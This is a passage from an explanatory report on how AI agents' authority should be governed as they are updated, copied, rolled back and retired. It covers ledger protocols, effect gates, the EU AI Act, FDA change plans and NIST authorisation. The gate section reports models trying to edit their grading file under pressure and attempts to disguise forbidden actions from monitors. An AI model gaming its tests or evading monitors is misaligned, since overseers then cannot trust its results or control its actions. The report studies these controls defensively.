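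An ordinary update blocks only the old version. When the May version takes over, the ledger blocks the January version but does not add it to the list of cuts, because doing so would disable the May version too.

Suppose the May model makes mistakes and the company wants the earlier one back in June. The protocol treats this rollback as a new generation with old parts. The restored model needs a fresh approval and can receive only what the May version has left.

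Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state can bring back authority that it has already used. When Zheng, Yang and colleagues did this in *ACRFence* (2026), both attempts to reuse a used approval succeeded on a server that checked only the approval's signature, and every such attempt failed on a server that recorded its use. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) notes that the systems that check an agent's actions also depend on the layer that saves and resumes its work. If the payment agent's running total were part of its saved state, restoring that state would also restore the allowance it had already spent. A ledger outside the agent avoids this, provided nobody restores the ledger to an earlier state as well.

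Requiring fresh approval slows the company down in an emergency. Even if it knows that the January version worked well, it has to wait for someone independent to approve going back to it.

### How well the protocol performed

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases and decided in advance whether each should pass or fail. Twenty-four apply four kinds of change to six parts of an agent: its code, model, skills, memory policy, enforcement settings and the software that turns its policy into rules. Harmless rewrites and reductions in authority should pass, while expansions of authority and attempts to weaken the controls should fail. The other eight cases are an ordinary replacement, a fresh grant and six attacks on the lineage or the shared budget. In total, 14 cases should pass and 18 should fail.

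They ran every case twice, once through direct calls to the ledger and once through a message queue. All 64 runs gave the expected answer, which shows that the way a request arrives does not affect the result. Because both routes led to the same ledger, the two sets of runs are not independent tests of the rules.

Zhu and Wang also tested simpler rules on the same cases. They programmed these rules themselves and did not test other people's products.

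| Rule | Correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The grant continues as long as the session does | 14 |
| Any change to the files ends the grant | 18 |
| Revoking a delegation also revokes everything below it | 23 |
| Each new version must stay below its parent's ceiling | 29 |
| The full protocol | 32 |

Checking each version against a ceiling gave the wrong answer in only three cases. Those three are the reason to keep a ledger of the whole population, but Zhu and Wang chose the mix of cases, so the scores don't show how often such cases arise in practice. A system's perfect score on its designers' own cases mainly shows that it follows its specification.

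In another test, they planted 28 violations in the records and recalculated the surrounding hashes so the records looked intact. A separately written checker rejected all 28 by reconstructing the history and finding contradictions, such as a version that spent money after it had been replaced. This is a stronger test than looking for a broken hash, though it covers only the violations they thought of. It doesn't address whether an outsider could confirm each change to the ledger's state without trusting the company.

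They also stopped the program at 16 points while it was saving a handover to disk. After each restart, exactly one version was active, the old one in 12 cases and the new one in four. The test covered replacement on one machine, not a ledger spread across several.

Zhu and Wang connected the ledger to two public systems whose agents can change or reproduce. They took one descendant from OurArk that had inherited 176 files and changed 162 of them. They also used the editing tool of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, to make one change that they had written themselves. In both cases, the ledger activated the new version and rejected the old one. They did not run the Darwin Gödel Machine's own evolution process, and neither system's developers have adopted the ledger.

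### What the proofs assume

Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol prevents all six failures if ten assumptions hold. The first is complete mediation, so the proofs don't cover a copy that can pay through an unguarded route. Others are that the ledger records each generation's parent before that generation is activated, that nobody can rewrite the ledger, that certifiers are independent, and that the description of each action keeps every detail the policy needs.

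The proofs do not cover whether a changed program behaves like the old one or whether a certifier judged it correctly. They also cannot undo a payment that the ledger permitted before a revocation.

The protocol does not cover merging. Suppose the two July copies each learn something useful, and in August the company combines their code into one agent. The ledger allows the combined agent only one parent for authority purposes, so it can inherit the remaining budget of one copy but not the sum of both. To give it more, the company would have to stop all the active copies and issue a new grant.

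### A fixed boundary with learning inside it

Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, an agent that writes new skills for itself every hour would need outside approval every hour. For robots that keep learning after deployment, *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the agent's identity by what it is allowed to do and leaves out the parts that change.

At deployment, the operator fixes a *boundary commitment*. It states the robot's purpose, its forbidden actions, the limit of its authority, its list of capabilities, the structure of its memory, the bodies it may occupy, who may update it, and how auditors can check it. A hash of this commitment is the robot's public identity. The hash excludes the model's weights, the contents of its memory and its individual skills, so the robot can learn without becoming a different individual.

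Changes within the boundary need no approval, but the system logs them. To widen the boundary, the operator must sign a transaction called MODIFY, which changes the public hash. For example, a robot that learns that a glass shelf bends and that it should grip lower can keep this lesson without a signature. It would cross the boundary if it turned the lesson into a general rule to ignore grip limits when uncertain.

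A gate enforces the commitment by checking what each action would do, whatever the agent calls it. In a companion report, *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers prove a limit on how often an agent can exceed its authority:

probability of a violation ≤ δ_A + δ_impl + δ_hash

The first term is the chance that the gate misjudges an action's effect at some point during the run. The second is the chance that an action bypasses the gate or exploits a fault in it, and the third is the chance that someone substitutes a different commitment with the same hash. The formula has no term for how well the agent learns. An agent that learns something badly wrong may propose more forbidden actions, but the gate still blocks them. The proof requires that the agent cannot edit the gate, the commitment or the operator's signatures.

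The gate also has to check combinations of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a secret and to send messages, but not to send the secret. Qin and colleagues therefore treat the flow of data from one action to the next as an effect in its own right. The problem is similar to Zhu and Wang's combined permissions, but it arises within a single agent.

Their tests used small open models that repaired faulty programs. Without the gate, and under repeated pressure to succeed, two of the models tried to edit their grading file in 27% and 31% of runs, and in all 12 runs on each model's worst task. With the gate, no such edit went through. They then tried 32 ways of disguising forbidden actions. A filter based on names let 75% through, while the strongest monitor, which followed what each action touched as it ran, let none through. The 32 included a kind of attack that had defeated their simpler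 monitors before they built the strongest one, so this result does not show how well it would handle unfamiliar attacks.

Judging an action's effects correctly is the hard part. Qin and colleagues accept that no general method can judge the effects of arbitrary programs, and they recommend restricting agents to a limited set of actions that a monitor can follow. They also built a robot system that implements the lifecycle steps, but they know of no test that has taken one agent through its whole life under such controls.

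The gate could enforce the payment agent's supplier list and 100-unit limit however much the agent learned. But as with Faramesh, the gate might be unable to distinguish a good forgery from a genuine invoice, so it would not protect the company if a new model were worse at recognising forgeries. Zhu and Wang's certifier would at least have an occasion to test how well the new model recognises them.

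Copies are another weak point because the hash depends only on the commitment. Two copies with the same commitment would have the same identity unless the commitment named each one. Neither paper gives a rule for dividing a budget between copies.

### Which changes need a new approval

The three designs differ in which changes during the payment agent's life they would send back to a person or an outside certifier. For Zhu and Wang, the table is based on the prototype.

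| Change | Zhang and Zhang | Zhu and Wang | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for editing bank details | Yes, unless the envelope and ceiling allow it | Yes, and a successor cannot gain a permission its parent lacked | Yes, unless the boundary already allows its effects |
| New model | If outside the envelope | Yes | If it comes from a new supplier |
| Second copy | If outside the envelope | Yes, with a divided budget | For a robot, yes if it needs a new body |
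| New entry in memory | If outside the envelope | No, unless the memory policy changes | No, if its effects stay within the boundary |
| Return to an earlier version | If outside the envelope | Yes | If the earlier boundary was wider |
| Departure of the owner | No | No | No |

Zhang and Zhang's column is the most flexible because it leaves most of the answers to whoever writes the grant, but that person has to predict months ahead which changes will be harmless. Zhu and Wang's rule is easier to apply but requires more approvals. Qin and colleagues require the fewest approvals, partly because they expect people who must sign too often to stop reading what they sign.

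Their rule about new suppliers is hard to enforce when the model runs on somebody else's computers. A provider can replace the model without changing its name, and behavioural tests may not reveal the switch. Qin and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different providers, the same 24 questions and got identical answers every time. Zhu and Wang's ledger could also fail to record the switch if the company's settings still named the same model.

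A company could combine the designs. Zhu and Wang suggest that the evidence for a new generation could include a finding that the change falls within Zhang and Zhang's envelope. An effect gate could let the agent learn between approved versions, while the ledger controlled copies and budgets. The company would still need its own rule for what happens when the owner leaves, and product law might treat a change as significant even if all three designs allowed it.

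## What do laws require when an AI system changes after approval?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes its method from product safety law. The company responsible for a *high-risk* AI system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it, and again after certain changes. Other systems are exempt from this procedure unless a change makes them high-risk.

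### Is the payment agent high-risk?

A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it is intended for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists the eight Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democracy. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan.

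Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list. The company could therefore give the payment agent a new tool, replace its model, copy the agent and leave it without an owner, all without any assessment under the Act. The company would still have a few general duties, such as helping its staff learn about AI.

A small change in the agent's job could make it high-risk. Suppose many of the suppliers are freelance drivers, and the company builds a version of the agent to rate their work and decide whose contracts to renew. Annex III covers decisions about work contracts, so this *driver agent* would be high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that a company that creates an agent for such a purpose can take on the duties of a *provider*, normally the organisation that develops a system. The company would also be the *deployer*, the organisation that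 uses the system.

An AI system's intended purpose generally determines whether it is high-risk. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), authorities would look for that purpose in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which are not binding, keeping a person involved does not remove high-risk status.

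A general assistant's purpose can be hard to determine when a company gives it to all its staff. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a case in which human resources staff rank job candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system.

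### Which changes require a new assessment?

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a *substantial modification*. The change must come after the system has gone on sale or into use, and it must meet this test:

not planned in the first assessment, and (compliance affected or intended purpose changed)

This assessment is a *conformity assessment*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessor. The company would do its own assessment of the driver agent, so "approval" would mean a declaration signed by the company.

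The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current deployer, so a company cannot avoid the rule by changing a system only for its own use. The Commission's *Recital 128* describes the changed system as a new one, and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of such a modification.

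Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation. If the driver agent adjusts its ratings every week as deliveries come in, the company can avoid weekly assessments by setting out beforehand what may change and within what limits.

CERRE shows how hard the line is to draw. A retailer buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources department then uses the system to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. It is less sure about four smaller changes:

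- using the system for every job the retailer advertises
- retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications
- changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off through the vendor's own settings
- replacing the underlying model with a newer version

The third leaves the code and training data unchanged but may put different people on the shortlist. The fourth is the payment agent's change in May, and the answer depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to write that assessment broadly. Whoever writes a grant in Zhang and Zhang's design has similar freedom, since a broader envelope permits more changes.

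A company that makes a substantial change may not have to redo all its tests and documents. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which CERRE cites, allows a manufacturer to reuse them for the parts that the change does not affect.

The company might test an update on real users by letting the new model rate one driver in ten and comparing the results. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows such tests for high-risk systems, with a test plan, registration and the informed consent of those affected. CERRE points out that such a trial could count either as research on the new version or as use of a modified system, and that treating it as use could require a new assessment before the trial begins.

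As of June 2026, the Commission's AI Office had not yet issued its guidelines on substantial modification. The drafts it published in May concern classification. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a later draft, a template for the fundamental rights assessment. Certain deployers must carry out this assessment before using an Annex III system and update it if relevant facts change. The Commission is taking comments on the template until 15 January 2027.

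### Small changes and linked systems

The definition covers one change to one system, which leaves two difficulties. The first is that many small updates can add up to a different system even if none of them is substantial. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking the combined effect periodically, though it worries about the cost.

The second arises when systems depend on one another. CERRE imagines a hospital with four assessed systems from different vendors. System A estimates the risk of an operation. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. System D allocates beds partly based on C's results. A's vendor retrains it on data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people, and a plan declared in advance covers the update. But the same risk estimate now means something slightly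 different, so B and C may receive values outside the range their vendors tested. C could then miss a deteriorating patient, even though nobody has modified C.

The draft classification guidelines address part of this problem. According to Mondaq, they treat several systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and they extend this to agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. A company could not avoid the rules by splitting the driver agent into one agent that collects data and another that rates drivers. But this test determines only whether the combination is high-risk. CERRE finds it unclear where in such a combination a substantial modification takes place and which company has to deal with it.

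### Who becomes responsible after a change?

Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, makes a substantial modification to it, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. If a haulage firm bought the driver agent and substantially modified it, the firm would have to carry out the new assessment.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the original provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system" but remains responsible for the versions it sold to others. It must also help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving targeted access for testing. If it doesn't, it can now be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

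The original provider has no duty to help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor of a general assistant could put this restriction in its terms, leaving customers to document the system without its help. A separate rule requires suppliers of parts for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the help they will give, and CERRE finds it unclear whether the restriction would also release the vendor from that rule.

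The Act also does not clearly require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider. If the provider later discovers a fault, it may not know which modified versions contain the faulty part.

### Logs, monitoring and withdrawal

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months is short for an agent's history. If a driver complained in December about a rating from March, the company might already have lawfully deleted the log.

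The provider must keep the technical documentation longer, for ten years, and the documentation must describe the relevant changes made during the system's life. The provider also needs procedures for managing modifications. Together, the two come close to a lifecycle record, but they concern the system's conformity and need not show, for example, that the engineer who replaced the model was allowed to do so under the company's own rules.

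Article 72 requires providers to carry out *post-market monitoring* by collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This could reveal gradual drift that the definition of substantial modification may not cover. The 2026 amendment dropped a planned compulsory template and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027.

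Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform the companies that distribute or use the system. *Withdrawal* stops further supply, while a *recall* takes back or disables systems that deployers already have. These duties depend on a defect, and the Act has no equivalent for a system that works well but is no longer needed.

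### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because standards and national authorities were not ready, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems connected with regulated products. Articles 43 and 72 are not in the postponed sections, but they have little effect until the article that defines high-risk systems applies.

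If a high-risk system is already in use when the rules start, they apply to it only after a significant change in its design, which the Act's recitals treat as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the company puts the driver agent into service in January 2027, it could still use the agent outside the high-risk rules in 2028, as long as it doesn't significantly change its design. Replacing the model might end the exemption, which gives the company a reason to keep an old model even if a safer one is available.

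Under the amendment's recitals, once one "individual unit" has lawfully gone into use, the exemption also covers later units "of the same type and model". If a copy of the 2027 driver agent were started in July 2028, it would therefore count as an old system.

### Changing the model underneath

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks and are built into other companies' systems. These rules have applied since August 2025. Providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and give information to companies that build on the models. A company that changes a model can become a provider too.

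The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold in terms of *compute*, the number of calculations used in training. The modifier becomes a provider if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original model

Suppose the company takes a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, that a developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens:

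- original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴
- threshold: one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴
- further training on 100 million tokens of old invoices: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹

The company would need 50,000 times as much further training to reach the threshold. If it did not know the original figure, the threshold would be a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with *systemic risk*, the Act's highest category, and a third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²², for any other model. A company that modifies a model and crosses the threshold has to document only its modification, not the whole model. CERRE adds that the Act's recitals exempt some companies that use their own model purely for internal work, as long as the work is not essential to a service for others and does not affect people's rights, and the model does not have systemic risk.

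According to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach the threshold. Compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, because a short period of training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. The threshold also does not apply to most of the changes to the payment agent during the year. Adding the new tool in March involves no training, and switching to a different model in May does not modify either model.

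### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for changes agreed in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without asking again. The agency's guidance of December 2024 on devices that use AI divides a plan into three parts:

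1. **The planned changes.** The manufacturer describes each one specifically enough to test it. The description covers whether the software will make the change automatically, and whether every device will get the same update or devices in different hospitals may come to differ.
2. **The method.** This part sets out where new data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will receive and learn of the update.
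3. **The effects.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Suppose a plan allows a manufacturer to retrain its software on images from a new type of scanner. The manufacturer collects the images, retrains the model and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer records the results in its quality system, updates the instructions and releases it. If it fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

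A change outside the plan requires a new submission if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. Changing the plan itself also generally requires one, because otherwise a manufacturer could authorise its own changes by adding them to the plan.

In February 2020, before the 2022 law, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance with a plan of this kind. The software guides medical staff in real time as they take ultrasound images of the heart. In one study supporting the decision, eight nurses without expertise in ultrasound used it to take images, and five cardiologists judged the images' quality. The plan let the manufacturer improve the software after those tests, within limits the FDA had reviewed.

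US law also prevents planned changes from lowering the standard for later products. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. Otherwise each device could differ slightly from the one it was compared with and then become the comparison for the next.

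These plans resemble Zhang and Zhang's transition envelope, but a regulator reviews the boundary and each change has a test attached. They also address combined effects, which the EU definition leaves out. However, the manufacturer has to know in advance what it will want to change, which is easier for a scanner's software than for an agent whose users keep finding new uses for it.

### State laws on frontier developers

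California and New York regulate developers of the most powerful models, mainly by requiring disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and explain material changes to it within 30 days. The Act does not require an independent audit, but these larger developers must describe how far they used outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety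 incidents. The company with the payment agent trains no such model, so neither law would apply to it, but the developer of the new model it adopted in May might have to publish a report on that model.

### The agent's year under these laws

None of these regimes would require a new approval for the payment agent at any point in its year, because it is not high-risk under EU rules, it is not a medical device, and the company that runs it is not a frontier developer. The table therefore uses the driver agent, in a year when the EU rules apply in full, on the hypothetical assumption that a plan like the FDA's could cover it.

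| Event | EU AI Act | Plan like the FDA's |
|---|---|---|
| January: creation | The company assesses the system before use | The regulator reviews the system and the plan |
| March: new tool | New assessment if the tool was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | New submission if the tool is outside the plan and could significantly affect safety |
| May: new model | Same test as in March | No submission if the plan describes the replacement and the new model passes |
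| July: second copy | No new assessment if the design is unchanged | No new submission |
| September: owner leaves | The company must assign oversight to another competent person | No new submission |
| December: retirement | No approval needed, but the company must keep its records | No approval needed |

When the owner leaves in September, the Act does more than the three technical designs for changing agents, none of which responds to the departure. It requires deployers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the head of accounts had that role for the driver agent, the company would be in breach until it replaced her. CERRE also lists changes to oversight arrangements among those that may affect compliance. But the breach would not stop the agent, and an authority might never hear of it.

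### Products, models and running agents

The EU's high-risk rules regulate a system as a product, with a provider and an intended purpose, and the FDA regulates a device. The EU's rules on general-purpose models and the two state laws cover models and the companies that develop them. None of them treats a running agent, with its own memory, credentials and remaining budget, as the thing to be approved. The 2026 amendment does mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is qualified to assess.

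This matters most when an agent changes itself. A provider under the Act has to be a person or an organisation, so an agent that rewrites its own instructions cannot become one. The exception for learning systems may cover such changes if the company planned for them. Otherwise, the system may have undergone a substantial modification that no person decided to make. CERRE raises a similar problem about general assistants that can plan and use tools. One might start ranking job applicants as a step in a larger task, although nobody deployed it for that purpose. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to this case and asks for guidance on whether the provider or the company using the assistant should be responsible.

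Two copies of the driver agent have the same design and purpose, so the law has little reason to distinguish them, and one assessment covers both. That assessment would not reveal that each copy has a separate 100-unit budget, or that one has saved a false rule from a supplier's email. When a company retires a product, withdrawing it stops its supply, and a recall can disable the units in use, but neither requires the company to check that no forgotten copy still has a working credential.

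### Why regulate products and providers?

This choice is reasonable because a provider has an address, staff and money, so an authority can question it, order it to fix a fault and fine it. An agent has none of these, and its operator can delete it and start another within seconds. According to Uuk, after the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices. The Commission could ask this without first identifying every agent involved.

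Regulating products is also more practical because a company may start thousands of short-lived agents in a day, and no authority could assess each of them. If the agents share a design, they also share its faults, so one assessment can find a fault and one recall can remove it from all of them. The provider is usually the party that knows how the system was built and can repair it.

Requiring approval for every change to every agent would also discourage repairs. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification for this reason. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that interpretation, supported its series of papers, but the concern is reasonable. An employer that needed a new assessment to correct a biased rating might put off the correction.

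The argument is strongest for faults that come from the design. It is weaker for agents that start out identical and then diverge, because their memories, tools and permissions come from the people who use them. The company can know that an engineer has connected the driver agent to the bank, and that the person who allowed this has left, but the provider of the agent's model cannot. The Act already gives deployers of high-risk systems oversight duties, but these don't cover an agent that only pays invoices, so the company has to make its own rules for it.

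## What do security and management standards cover between creation and retirement?

A company that has to write its own rules for a payment agent can borrow from existing standards. Security standards have long covered changes to approved computer systems, newer standards cover how organisations manage AI, and technical protocols handle accounts and permissions. Few of these legally bind private companies. The most detailed rules on keeping an approval up to date come from the US government, which applies them to its own systems.

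### The authorisation to operate

Suppose a US federal agency runs the payment agent. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* requires an *authorising official*, a senior manager who answers for the system, to decide whether the agency can accept the risk of using it. The official reads the security and privacy plans, the assessors' findings, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. If the risk is acceptable, the official signs an authorisation to operate; otherwise the system stays off, or stops if it is already running.

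This approval covers a whole system, and an agent may be only one part of it. If the agency adds the payment agent to an already authorised finance system, the official may treat the agent as a change to that system.

Agencies used to renew these approvals every three years. GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* reported in 2014 that the requirement was 14 years old and that agencies were slow to abandon it. Under that schedule, if nobody recognised the payment agent's new tool in March as important, the tool could go unreviewed for 34 months. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) described how agencies could move to continuous review, which NIST included in the second revision of its framework (SP 800-37) in December 2018. The framework calls the older method "point-in-time", meaning the one-off approval of a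 system rather than a check on a single action.

### What keeps an approval alive

Under *ongoing authorisation*, an approval has no fixed end date. It lasts as long as the official continues to accept the risk, based on current evidence. Before a system can move to this arrangement, the agency must review it from scratch and have a working programme for monitoring its security. The official then signs a new decision, which replaces the one with the end date.

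The evidence comes from regular reports that summarise, at a minimum, what has changed in the plans, the assessment results and the list of weaknesses since the last report. Automated tools can gather much of this, and people assess whatever the tools cannot. If a system failure could do moderate or serious harm, someone who meets the agency's standards of independence must produce and analyse the evidence.

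The agency decides how often the official reviews the reports. Certain events call for an immediate review as well. NIST gives these examples, among others:

- information about a new threat or weakness
- a growing number of problems found by monitoring
- a new task for the system
- a new authorising official
- a significant change to the system or its surroundings
- a change in the supply chain that affects security or privacy

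A change is significant if it is likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. The tool for editing bank details would probably qualify. The new model in May resembles an upgraded application, one of NIST's examples. But the examples date from 2018 and do not mention models, prompts or an agent's memory. Each agency sets its own criteria, and an agency that wrote them with operating systems and network connections in mind might not review a rewritten prompt.

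The second copy in July might need no new approval, because NIST allows a *type authorisation*, in which one set of documents covers many identical installations. The official responsible for each location still has to accept the risk of using the system there. The rule was designed for installations that stay the same, but two copies of the payment agent that start with the same software may save different things in memory.

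If the authorising official leaves, the successor must review the documents and either sign a new decision, set new conditions or start a fresh authorisation. Signing explicitly transfers responsibility to the successor, a step that none of the technical designs for changing agents requires. However, these steps begin when a successor arrives and do not suspend the system while the post is vacant. They might not apply to the head of accounts, since an agency would be more likely to make her the *system owner*, who runs the system day to day. NIST's examples do not include the departure of a system owner, though an agency could add it.

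A separate task in the framework covers retirement and requires the agency to erase storage media where necessary, keep the required records, update its inventory and notify users. The agency must also check whether other systems relied on security controls that the retired system provided. These steps also apply to parts of a system, so they would cover the payment agent even if the rest of the finance system stayed in use.

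Ongoing authorisation can be slow to stop an agent. An event can prompt an immediate review, but the agent may continue to pay invoices while the official reads the evidence. The official can also withdraw an authorisation, for example because the monitoring has failed, but someone has to tell the official about the failure. Under Zhang and Zhang's design, by contrast, a change outside the agreed limits suspends the agent before its next protected action.

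NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, the planned versions include one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

### Two standards for managing AI

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, is separate from the similarly named security framework. It is voluntary and applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI. It groups its advice into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

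At the design stage, the company should document the payment agent's purpose and setting, identify who could be harmed, and decide whether to go ahead. Once the agent is in use, the monitoring plan should include a procedure for managing changes. The framework also recommends an inventory of AI systems, a way to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, and a procedure for retiring systems safely. It leaves the details to the company, which could follow it with a one-page procedure or an elaborate one.

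ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A company can adopt it voluntarily and pay an outside body to certify that it complies. A company that adopts it must assess risks and effects on people at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. It must also control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones.

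An annex lists more specific controls, such as documenting the design, testing the system before use, monitoring it and recording events. A company may leave out a control if it justifies doing so. The annex has no separate control for retirement, although one control requires the company to document the people and skills needed for stages including decommissioning. A certified company could therefore have a thorough procedure for introducing the payment agent and a weak one for retiring it.

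### Having a procedure and following it

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the company's management system, not the payment agent. Suppose the company has a procedure requiring a security manager to approve every new model, and an engineer replaces the agent's model without that approval. The procedure is still in place, and the certificate remains valid unless an auditor finds a serious enough failure.

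Auditors work from samples, which makes a single violation easy to miss. Suppose the company makes 400 changes to its AI systems in a year, four of them without approval, and an auditor examines 20 changes at random. The chance that all four fall outside the sample is

(380/400) × (379/399) × (378/398) × (377/397) ≈ 0.81

so the auditor would miss every violation about four times in five. The real chance may be higher, because an auditor who picks changes from the company's change records cannot pick one that has no record. To find the model change in May, the auditor would have to compare the records with the model that is actually running.

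Federal rules come closer to providing evidence about individual changes. Under SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, agencies approve or reject each proposed change to the parts of a system they have placed under control, document the decision and keep the record. The record would show that someone approved a new model in May, but on its own it would not show that the approver had the right to do so, or that the engineer installed the model the approver had examined.

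A duty to have a procedure is still useful, because it gives employees a rule to follow and gives an auditor a standard for judging whether the engineer did anything wrong in the May change. But the certificate is not evidence that a particular change was legitimate.

### What OAuth and SCIM do

OAuth and SCIM are protocols, so they specify how systems exchange messages about access. They do not determine who should have it.

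OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The head of accounts signs in to the company's payment service, which shows her what access the agent is requesting. If she agrees, an authorisation server issues an *access token*, a credential that permits certain operations for a limited time. The agent presents the token with each request, and the service checks it.

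South recommends tokens that name both the person who granted the authority and the agent that uses it, so that a service's records can distinguish the agent from its user. The payment log could then show that the agent made a payment using authority granted by the head of accounts. A draft extension to OAuth describes how to obtain such a token for an AI agent.

The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems. A personnel system can use it to open an account for a new employee in each program she needs, and to close them all when she leaves. An experimental extension would treat agents the same way, giving each its own entry, owners and group memberships.

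The extension would help when the head of accounts leaves. Ordinary SCIM could close her own accounts but leave the agent's open. If each agent's entry named its owner, the company could find every agent she was responsible for. South recommends standard procedures for transferring ownership, so that an agent does not depend on one person's account. But the company would have to decide that an agent without an owner must stop, and program its systems to enforce this.

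For retirement, South wants a SCIM deletion command to remove the agent's identity from every connected system. If a company only withdraws the agent's current credentials, the agent may remain registered and trusted, and someone could issue it new credentials. But Surapani and colleagues warn against deleting the record of an agent's past authority. A company can satisfy both by deleting the agent's live accounts and keeping their history in a separate archive, though the deletion command will not create that archive.

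### Where these protocols fall short

According to South, current methods work well when one agent uses several tools inside one organisation while its user is present. They work less well when the agent works without its user, passes work to other agents or deals with other organisations.

An agent may keep working without its user, and its access token may expire before a long task ends. South describes an agent that spends days or weeks arranging equipment, accounts and benefits for a new employee. Such an agent needs a lasting identity of its own, which is also a more valuable target for a thief. When the agent needs a decision, a protocol called CIBA can send the request to a person's phone. If the payment agent reached a 30-unit invoice at 2 a.m., it could ask a manager for approval and continue with smaller invoices. CIBA is already a published standard, but it depends on the company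 sending the request to someone who still has the right to approve it.

**Delegation across organisations.** Inside one company, a single identity service can verify the identity of every employee and agent. South describes a financial adviser's agent that collects a client's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. None of the three controls the others' identity services, so each needs a way to verify that the client authorised the request. Draft standards would let the agent exchange a token from one organisation for a token from another that still identifies both the client and the agent.

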